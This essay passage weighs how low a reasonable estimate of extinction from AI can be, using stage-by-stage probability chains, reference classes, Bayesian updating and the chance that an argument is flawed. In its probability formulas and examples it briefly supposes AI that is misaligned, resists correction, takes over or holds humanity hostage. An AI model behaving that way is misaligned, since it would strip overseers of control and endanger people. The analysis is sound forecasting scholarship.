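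Disaster requires all five to fail, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. (The example of the mild and severe worlds gave the same figure by coincidence.) This figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline. The blogger added about 8 percent for the risk of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. He called himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still thought it insane that the risk was so high.

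It doesn't take much more optimism to turn his 2.6 percent into 0.1. He would arrive at about that figure if he raised the three middle probabilities from 70, 70 and 60 percent to 90, 90 and 86, or if he changed only his confidence in ordinary training, to 99 percent. Many people would find the first set of changes easier to accept.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote a long reply. He objects to the first item because the 10 percent includes the chance of a worldwide ban, and he thinks it is perverse to draw comfort from the possibility that people will stop. He also objects to the method.

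### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of such calculations complain that a long enough chain makes anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 50 percent each give about 0.1 percent, whatever the outcome. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump passed the first four. Silver's method would then have given him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

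Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that tend to occur together. First, people don't revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine that the early stages have happened, as in the example of the mild and severe worlds. Similarly, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than Silver had assumed. Second, people overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities because 95 percent sounds overconfident, so each extra stage lowers the answer, and someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

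This last mistake might explain Carlsmith's result. Soares writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will end up near 1.5 percent with six stages and near 12.5 percent with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares then tested himself and got 77 percent with three stages and 69 percent with six. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either.

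Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, though, so dividing an event into stages can't be a fallacy in itself. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an egregious example, but Kaufman pointed out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) admits that it is very hard to imagine being surprised several times and to update fully on those surprises. But he notes that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a purchase by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. He would want many more examples than Yudkowsky's two before concluding that the method usually misleads.

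Carlsmith made a related point in his replies to Soares. Some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Giving that a substantial probability for fear of committing a fallacy would be a mistake. In his view, the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If several stages share a common cause, the forecaster should make that cause a stage of its own. His examples of such causes were rapid progress in AI, civilisation's general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things.

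Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge too. He said that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that his case differed from Silver's because a candidate who wins the early stages will probably win the rest, whereas better methods might still align an AI that ordinary training had failed to align. Harms replied that someone can say they have conditioned on the earlier stages without having done it properly. He objected especially to the blogger's remark that an "outside view" of each step, one that doesn't go into its details, leaves considerable uncertainty. To show what can go wrong, he supposed that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Although each year's estimate seems cautious, together they make the chance of extinction 63 percent.

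His example shows that the same carelessness can produce a high estimate as easily as a low one. The numbers have to fit the stages, and we can't judge whether they do from the length of the chain. A person who reaches 0.1 percent in three or four steps, and can explain why one failure wouldn't make the next much more likely, can answer the charge, but someone who needed ten steps probably can't.

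### Other routes to disaster

Even a perfect chain covers only one route. Harms lists several others that the blogger's five steps leave out or handle badly. People might use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon. One rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned. People might also lose power gradually as AI outcompetes them, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. Carlsmith acknowledged for the same reason that his figure was a lower bound, and guessed that the power-seeking scenarios he had missed would add a percentage point or two.

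How much a missing route matters depends on how likely it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* offers a simple case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds together two routes that both begin with transformative AI arriving and taking over. In one the AI is misaligned, and in the other it is aligned but won't accept correction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that the AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that it resists correction even if it isn't misaligned. If each is 10 percent, the route through misalignment contributes 0.1 percent and the route through resistance to correction adds 0.09, which nearly doubles the total but leaves it very low. To raise the estimate from 0.1 percent to 10, the omitted routes together would have to be 99 times as likely as the one already counted.

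Some omitted routes also end in outcomes other than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, and gives gradual, permanent disempowerment as a possible example of the second kind. Such disempowerment adds much more to p(doom) in the broad sense than to the risk that everyone dies, while a deliberately made plague could add to both.

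Sceptics object that one can always add another route to the list. Ten routes at 1 percent each come to almost 10 percent, and few people will give a route 0.01 percent just after reading a vivid description of it. In the surveys, people readily wrote 1 percent when they meant "hardly ever". Many routes also overlap. Extinction by engineered viruses and extinction by swarms of drones may both require a misaligned superintelligence that nobody can stop, so adding their probabilities as though they were separate dangers counts the same failure twice. If researchers solve alignment, both become far less likely.

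The worried side can answer that some risks add up across developers. If twenty developers each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 2 percent. Anyone who puts the risk for the whole world at 0.1 percent must therefore expect few developers to build superintelligent AI, or think each developer's risk is far below 0.1 percent, or think that safe systems would contain the unsafe ones.

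Another way to check an estimate is to start with the chance of survival. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is easy and the research culture is competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He offered the numbers as an illustration, not as his own view. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without all three, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that all three conditions are necessary, which is easy to miss when the probabilities are simply multiplied.

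*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6 percent. For the risk to be 0.1 percent, each would need about an 18 percent chance of failing. A list like this can make the calculated risk too high, the opposite of the error that Carlsmith's can cause, because it may omit other ways of surviving, such as rival AI systems keeping one another in check.

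Ideally, a forecaster would get the same answer from a chain of failures, a list of ways to survive and a direct guess. But when superforecasters worked through Carlsmith's premises, their medians for the six steps multiplied to about 0.2 percent, while their median for the overall probability was 1 percent. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the product of several medians need not match any individual's product. Still, a forecaster who found a fivefold gap between her own two answers would have to decide which one she believed, and she could not settle that by arithmetic.

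## What starting probability is reasonable for something that has never happened?

No superintelligence has existed before, so a forecaster who wants a starting probability has to base it on frequencies from events that seem similar. Forecasters call such a set of events a reference class. Depending on which class they choose, a very low estimate can require strong evidence or hardly any.

### Which past events resemble superintelligence?

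*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) was apparently the first attempt to collect reference classes for superhuman AI. The table shows the chance of extinction within fifty years that each class suggests. The averages are weighted toward the underlying figures that Freitas-Groff trusted more.

| Reference class | Examples of what it includes | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
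| Alleged extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% |
| AI systems so far | Recorded accidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Product defects | Recalled cars, withdrawn drugs | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Past technologies that someone might have feared would kill everyone | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | Large animals after humans arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% |

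The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest, and 0.1 percent lies between them. The method of averaging also makes a large difference. A geometric mean, which gives very small figures more influence, lowers the result for displaced species from 6.7 to 0.52 percent. For all the classes combined, the ordinary average is about 4 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.03 percent. Two people who accept all of Freitas-Groff's data could therefore reach estimates on opposite sides of 0.1 percent by averaging it differently.

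Superintelligence can be placed in the class of alleged threats, meaning things that people say could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff included only dangers whose size someone had estimated at least partly from data. He suspects that the resulting probability is too low for AI, because it is hard to kill every human by accident, and a system with its own goals might do it on purpose. But the probability could also be too high, because the case that superintelligence could cause extinction consists mostly of arguments, while scientists have good evidence that a large enough asteroid could cause a mass extinction.

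For inventions, Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for events that have never occurred. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the rule gives the next one a chance of

P(extinction) = 1 / (2 + 2*n*)

The rule gives 50 percent before any inventions are counted, and each invention humanity survives lowers the figure. Counting nine broad categories of invention gives 5 percent, and counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6 percent. A figure of 0.1 percent would require humanity to have survived 499 inventions. The result depends so much on choices such as whether to count gunpowder and dynamite as one invention or two that a forecaster can hardly claim to have discovered the risk this way. Freitas-Groff thinks the result should perhaps serve as an upper limit, because the rule ignores everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

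The class of displaced species is the most alarming and the easiest to manipulate. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans reached them. If humans are the only comparable case of a highly intelligent newcomer, the starting probability is 50 percent. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so counting all eight species as cases lowers the probability to about 6 percent. Counting all of the roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 percent, almost exactly the 0.1 percent estimate.

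That last division is hard to defend because it treats the arrival of a new lemur species as comparable to that of superintelligence, when the worry is about what happened once one primate became far more capable than everything around it. Dividing by eight is more reasonable, though chimpanzees never had the technology that made humans so dangerous to other animals. On the other hand, people will design superintelligence, or at least the systems that build it, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

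The blogger Scott Alexander draws the same contrast more sharply in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture began has wiped out humanity, which suggests a base rate near zero. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander concludes that choosing a base rate is as hard as thinking about the question in any other way, because one has to argue for the choice.

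Freitas-Groff finds the objection less damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or low number. That seems right, but it also means that the prior can't be neutral. A forecaster who classes superintelligence with inventions already thinks of it as a tool that people use, while one who classes it with competing species thinks of it as an agent with its own goals. Much of the dispute about AI risk is over which description is correct.

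The same data give much higher figures for disempowerment. Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's current resources that superhuman AI would control range from about 16 to 26 percent. Anyone who uses these reference classes to defend a very low estimate of extinction should therefore expect AI to take over a substantial share of those resources.

### One in a million

Vasco Grilo, who has published many estimates of extinction risk, starts from the extinction rate of mammal species, which the table above does not include. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out is about one in a million in any one year and about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. Grilo divides the ten-year figure by ten for AI, because humans currently have tight control over its development. This gives about one in a million over the next ten years, which he compares to his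 own chance of being killed by lightning. At other times he has given estimates ten times lower. He says he would raise his estimate considerably if AI killed a million people within a year, or if a quantitative model with empirical inputs showed a high risk.

One critic replied that the lifespan of mammals is hardly relevant, because there was no significant technology for almost all of the last million years. He thought a better comparison was the disappearance of the other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Grilo also says that mammals usually die out because of a changing climate or competition from other species, and that neither is likely to finish off humans, who live all over the globe. But superintelligence would be a kind of competitor humans have never faced, and living on every continent protects a species much better against a drought than against a rival that can also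 reach every continent.

Grilo used historical records of war deaths to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from war is about 1 in 16 trillion. In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a researcher named Stephen, whose own earlier estimate was far higher, objected that changing such a small prior would take absurdly strong evidence. Someone who held it could look at 12,000 nuclear warheads and several dangerous conflicts and barely change their estimate. Stephen also doubted that wars before 1900 came from the same distribution as wars fought with modern weapons. Another commenter said that someone could apply the same method to deaths caused by machines in factories and on roads and "prove" that AI could never wipe anyone out.

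Grilo replied that the figure was only a prior, and agreed that an annual risk that low would make no sense for AI. His estimate for AI is far less extreme. If his figure of one in a million per decade held for the rest of the century, the total risk would be about 0.0007 percent, more than 130 times lower than 0.1 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent by 2100 therefore has to explain why Grilo's estimate is too low as well as why other people's are too high.

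### Why a clean record proves little

Many low priors depend on humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years. This is good evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and other dangers that existed throughout that time. If such dangers wiped out humanity every ten thousand years on average, we would be extraordinarily lucky to be here. But there was no superintelligence during that time, so our survival is only indirect evidence about its risk, because it shows that humans are hard to exterminate.

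Surviving earlier inventions is more relevant, though nine categories of invention are a small sample. If each had carried a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 1 percent chance of getting through all nine. The record makes a rate that high very unlikely. Under Bayes' rule, though, it barely changes the odds between 1 percent and 0.1 percent per category, because humanity would have survived all nine 91 percent of the time at the higher rate and 99 percent of the time at the lower one.

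Another problem, which Freitas-Groff calls observation selection, is that nobody is left to record an extinction. Suppose there are a thousand inhabited planets, with ten dangerous inventions on each. On half of the planets, each invention has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, and on the other half the chance is 20 percent. About 495 of the safer planets survive, but only about 54 of the more dangerous ones do. Survivors on both kinds of planet look back on ten inventions and no extinction.

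Somebody who knew these numbers could still infer that she was probably on one of the safer planets, since most of the survivors are. Philosophers disagree about whether we can reason this way about Earth, when we don't know of any other planets to compare it with. The clean record is still some evidence of safety, but it deserves less weight than one that an outsider had observed.

Smaller disasters are better evidence than the absence of extinction, because people survive to record them. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect several to have killed a tenth of humanity, and no invention has clearly done so. This is a fair reason to start with a fairly low probability for inventions in general. It is weaker evidence about a technology that might go from harmless to killing everyone without causing smaller disasters first.

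### Who has to make the case?

Since no reference class settles the matter, each side is tempted to claim that its own prior is the default and that the other side has to disprove it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, a conversation he shared in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the burden is on people who think AI will destroy humanity to make a more convincing case.

David Thorstad has developed this complaint into an argument against writers who hold that humanity should give great weight to the long-term future, partly by reducing the risk of extinction. He thinks their claims about that future, including the claim that AI poses a large near-term risk, are initially implausible, and that these writers haven't produced enough evidence to overcome that. Instead, he says, they insist that a claim deserves at least some modest probability, such as 1 percent, and then point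 out that 1 percent of an enormous loss is still enormous. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

To show what is wrong with it, Thorstad invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He might give it a probability below 1 in 10^100. We can invent any number of such futures, and because most of them exclude one another, they can't all have a probability of 1 percent. Very low probabilities are therefore normal for bold claims about the future, and anyone who proposes a higher one has to argue for it.

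Thorstad also criticized another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) had argued that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes was enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, since the 1 percent illustrated how expected value works and was not meant to persuade anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. He also rejected Thorstad's view of the burden of proof. He said that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that it is "just stacking the deck" to treat one's own prior as correct until someone refutes it.

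Thorstad is right that we shouldn't give a claim a probability of 1 percent just because someone has stated it. His argument works best against claims with many parts. The hypothesis at the centre of his dispute with Chappell, for example, is that the risk of extinction is very high now, will fall by several orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Extinction from AI this century is a much simpler claim. It covers every sequence of events in which AI kills everyone, so the only alternative is that AI doesn't, rather than countless equally detailed hypotheses. Companies are also spending heavily to build the technology, and experts warn that it could be lethal, neither of which is true of the carols.

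The argument also causes difficulty for people with very low estimates. A credence of 0.1 percent is 5,000 times Thorstad's own 0.00002 percent, so by his standards it is a substantial probability that needs evidence. Someone who holds it can't use his default to dismiss people who say 1 percent, because the same default would make her own estimate too high. She needs a reason for her number whether or not his default is correct. Courts can put the burden of proof on one side because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, and the law has already settled what the verdict should be in that case, but there is no such rule for credences.

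Chappell spreads his confidence across several ways of setting a prior. In his earlier post *X-Risk Agnosticism* he lists some of them: human history, which looks reassuring; the apparent absence of alien civilisations, which might mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves; expert opinion; and the direct arguments about each danger. He can't confidently rule out the methods that suggest a higher risk, so he gives them some weight. He considers anything from roughly 0.1 to 5 percent reasonable for the risk of existential catastrophe this century and leans towards 1 percent, but admits that these are "basically made-up numbers".

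Chappell's range covers every cause and includes permanent losses that people survive. Someone who put the total at 0.5 percent, well inside that range, and thought extinction from AI made up a fifth of it would arrive at 0.1 percent. Chappell also allows that people who know the subject better might reasonably go above or below his range.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) finds it unreasonable to be confident that there is no serious risk, or to think that a serious risk doesn't matter. His argument needs only the modest premises that superintelligence is possible in principle, that it has at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. A commenter objected that the prior for any particular decade should be far below 1 percent, since superintelligence might arrive in any of so many decades. The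 commenter noted that Ada Lovelace was already warning in the 1840s against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and that another century passed before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer.

Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a period of extraordinary progress, when serious experts think it may be near, than in a decade picked at random. He thought Lovelace and her contemporaries should also have considered rapid progress unusually likely in their time, even if they put the chance of hitting an obstacle at 99 percent. His argument seems the better one, and the progress of 2026 has strengthened it. It is a reason not to dismiss the risk, but someone who accepts all of his premises can still reach 0.1 percent if she thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon.

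### Arguing from ignorance

Some people try to argue from ignorance alone, without a reference class. The optimistic version is that nobody has any idea how AI will turn out, so it will be fine. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" and accuses Cowen of committing it.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, and argues that nobody can foresee those of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about AI risk for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how a complicated society might hold together. He supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it. His case for going ahead with AI rests largely on a separate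 claim, that the unusually stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.

In reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. Alexander considers several ways to complete Cowen's argument. One is that the base rate for extinction is very low, but this restarts the dispute over which reference class to use. Another is that we should assign zero probability to anything nobody has proved, but that rule would have been disastrous for a new virus.

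The remaining argument is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures and so has a probability of about 1 percent. This comes closest to what Cowen wrote, but the result depends on how we divide up the futures. If we split extinction into ten scenarios and leave the other 99 futures alone, its share rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Cowen may well be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction could happen in many ways, so it can still be probable overall.

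Cowen's point about pessimism still holds despite this criticism. Vivid stories of destruction probably do make people overestimate the risk, and a forecaster might lower her estimate a little to compensate. But ignorance alone can't justify that correction, which requires a view about how human judgement fails. Similarly, Scribner reports that Yann LeCun calls any guess about p(doom) a wild one, yet considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. LeCun has reasons for that ranking, and it has to rest on them rather than on ignorance.

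One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* says that uncertainty about whether AI is safe should move optimists and pessimists toward each other. Alexander says that 50 percent is the right answer under total uncertainty, as when someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". He uses the example to show that anyone with a different number must be relying on more than ignorance. His own figure for extinction from AI is 33 percent.

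With AI, the 50 percent rule leads to contradictions. If we know nothing, the chance of extinction by 2050 should be 50 percent, and so should the chance by 2100. Both can be true only if there is no risk between those dates. The chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity should also be 50 percent, which would mean that every such catastrophe kills everybody. And if we count three outcomes instead of two (extinction, permanent disempowerment, and neither), an even split puts extinction at 33 percent.

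We also know much more about extinction than about bloxors. Human extinction would require the deaths of some eight billion people on every continent, and species seldom disappear within a given century. But the most capable species has driven many others extinct. The first two facts suggest a lower probability and the third a higher one. Someone who weighs them is no longer arguing from ignorance and has no reason to expect a result near 50 percent.

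### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000

A low prior need not be a stubborn one. Suppose a forecaster begins with the mammal rate of one in a million per year and applies it to a century, which gives 1 in 10,000. Written out, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI will cause extinction ÷ probability of the evidence if it won't)

Her starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and a credence of 0.1 percent means odds of 1 to 999. The ratio in brackets therefore has to be 9,999 ÷ 999, or almost exactly 10. She needs evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a world that AI will destroy as in one that it won't.

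We can check this by imagining a million worlds, 100 of which AI will destroy. If the evidence appears in 80 percent of the doomed worlds and 8 percent of the others, she will see it in 80 doomed worlds and 79,992 safe ones. About 0.1 percent of the worlds in which she sees it are doomed.

Warnings from experts might raise her estimate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that Hinton had repeated his estimate of 10 percent and that Christiano saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hearing Hinton's figure again should hardly change her mind. Christiano's warning is more informative, because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. If she thought such a change of mind was four times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one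 that was not, her estimate would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, she would need further evidence that was about 2.5 times as likely in the doomed world. A second expert who had changed his mind after seeing the same test results would add much less, because the two warnings would have a common cause.

The starting probability determines how strong her evidence must be to reach 0.1 percent, and whether it must raise or lower her estimate. The table uses the averages from Freitas-Groff's classes, the mammal rate, and Grilo's figure of one in a million, which is treated here as her prior for the whole period.

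| Starting point | Prior | Evidence needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo's figure | 0.0001% | About 1,000 times as likely if AI will cause extinction |
| Alleged extinction threats | 0.0054% | 19 times as likely if AI will cause extinction |
| Mammal rate over a century | 0.01% | 10 times as likely if AI will cause extinction |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 41 times as likely if it won't |
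| Displaced species | 6.7% | 72 times as likely if it won't |

A ratio of 10 is modest. Many ordinary medical tests provide evidence that strong, and several years of surprising progress and expert alarm could plausibly add up to it. Somebody who started at 1 in 10,000 and now says 0.1 percent may therefore have taken the warnings quite seriously. Evidence that favours safety by a ratio of 72 is much harder to find. The best candidate is that people can shape an AI's goals while they build it, whereas no displaced species could shape the goals of its rivals. How strongly this favours safety depends on how well the shaping works.

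## Can a credence be that low when the reasoning behind it may be mistaken?

Suppose a forecaster's argument puts the risk of extinction at 0.01 percent. She can't simply adopt that figure as her credence, because the argument might contain a mistake. If it does, the risk could be much higher, so even a small chance of a mistake could add more to her credence than the 0.01 percent she calculated. This is the most general objection to very low estimates, and it doesn't depend on any premise about AI.

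The standard version comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. To get the overall probability, we also have to count the cases in which it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". P(X | not A) is the forecaster's fallback credence, which she would hold if she learned her argument was flawed.

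Say she gives her argument a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and her fallback is 10 percent. The cases where the argument is sound contribute 0.95 × 0.01 percent, or just under 0.01 percent. The cases where it is flawed contribute 0.05 × 10 percent, or 0.5 percent. Her total is about 0.51 percent, nearly all of it from the chance that her argument is flawed. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of a flaw and gives the highest fallback that would keep her total at 0.1 percent.

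| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk with a 10% fallback | Highest fallback that keeps the total at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.46% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 0.19% |

An argument with a bolder conclusion would hardly lower her estimate. Even if it concluded that extinction was impossible, a 5 percent chance that it was flawed, and a 10 percent risk of extinction if it was, would still leave her at 0.5 percent.

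To gauge how often reasoning is flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share of papers with flaws is at least that high, since many flawed papers don't deserve retraction. Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity existed and was heating it.

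Arguments about superintelligence have no established theory behind them, and nobody can test them on an actual superintelligence. A 5 percent chance that the forecaster's argument is seriously flawed seems generous to her, and 20 percent would not be harsh. At 20 percent, she can reach an overall risk of 0.1 percent only if she would still put the risk below 0.5 percent were the argument flawed, so she must already have thought the risk low before she relied on it.

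### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and the stars still exist. A 1999 analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

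The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated. The analysis did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. It ignored observation selection, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year.

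So experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument for years, though the corrected limit was lower than the original. The history of scientific error helps us estimate how often arguments fail, but it is much less useful for estimating how dangerous the world is when they do.

Another fear was that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would create a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published no probability for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of less than 10^-40 at a conference in Oxford. Their safety case had several layers. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should at least keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones on Earth. If both claims were wrong and such black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they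 would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each layer is a backup if the one before it fails, but they thought more work was needed. Even if the whole case had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the risk if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent to keep the expected deaths under 1,000. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

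Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but he rejected the calculation. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* he accepted that the physicists could be wrong. He objected that a speaker at the conference had pulled two numbers "out of thin air", at least one chance in 1,000 of a flaw and another one in 1,000 of disaster given a flaw. He also complained that no further physics paper could remove a doubt of the form "maybe the analysis is wrong, and who knows what happens then".

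The second complaint is overstated, because a new and independent argument does reduce the doubt. Disaster would then require both arguments to fail. The first complaint is harder to answer, because nobody knows how to measure the danger of a collider if the physics is wrong, and the result depends directly on that number.

The philosopher Robert Crease says in *Unknown unknowns* (2016) that people who invoke unknown dangers to close colliders do science a disservice. If a bare possibility of error were enough, he argues, it would be unsafe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it. People have described in some detail how superintelligence could kill everyone, which makes a tiny fallback probability harder to defend for AI than for a pencil, or even for a collider.

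### How far one argument can lower a risk

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay by Scott Alexander, makes the same point with an election. Suppose a model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. You should be much less confident than that, because people who build such models get confused, write faulty code or mix up the candidates far more often than one time in a billion. The model's figure is the confidence inside the argument, while your confidence outside it also depends on how much you trust the model.

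According to the essay, an argument you are 99 percent sure is sound can make a risk at most a hundred times smaller, however low the number it produces. Someone who would otherwise put extinction from AI at 10 percent can therefore barely reach 0.1 percent with one such argument, and only if the argument leaves almost no risk if sound.

Several arguments can lower the risk estimate further than one can, if they fail independently. If three such arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.8 percent, which lowers an estimate of 10 percent to about 0.08 percent. But arguments about AI often share assumptions. Suppose she believes that training makes AI obedient, that people would notice disobedience early, and that other AI systems would restrain a rogue one. If all three beliefs assume gradual progress, and she gives sudden progress a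 5 percent chance, her estimate goes back up to 0.5 percent.

### How often people are wrong when they are nearly certain

Experiments on confidence suggest that few people can justifiably be 99 percent sure of an argument. In one experiment that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977, participants saw pairs of causes of death, chose the one that killed more Americans, and gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. They were right about 73 percent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85 to 90 percent of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1. In a later round, participants remained far too confident even after the psychologists carefully explained how odds work.

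Alexander gives similar figures in a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. On true-or-false trivia, people who said they were 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5 percent of the time. He was replying to readers who complained that an online calculator of AI risk offered no probability below 0.01 percent.

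He also found overconfidence among readers of LessWrong, who think about probabilities more than most people do. In a survey of about 1,400 of them, about 80 were at least 99.9 percent sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 percent sure that they don't. One of these groups is wrong, so at least 80 of these 250 people were mistaken. If they had been well calibrated, we would expect about one in a thousand to be wrong.

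Later research confirms that people are often overconfident. When 2,024 British adults answered 30 general knowledge questions, they were 83 percent confident on average and got 68 percent right. But the psychologist Gigerenzer and his colleagues specified conditions under which overconfidence appears, disappears or reverses. One is how the experimenters choose the questions. People use rules of thumb that usually work, such as guessing that a city they have heard of is larger than one they haven't, so they look overconfident if the experimenters pick mostly exceptions.

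Practice seems to help too. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback. Tournament chess players also get constant feedback, but they still overrate themselves. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports that 3,388 of them overestimated their ability by 89 rating points on average. A player who really was that much stronger than an opponent would win about 63 percent of the points in their games. But a player could overrate their own skill and still give sensible odds on other matters.

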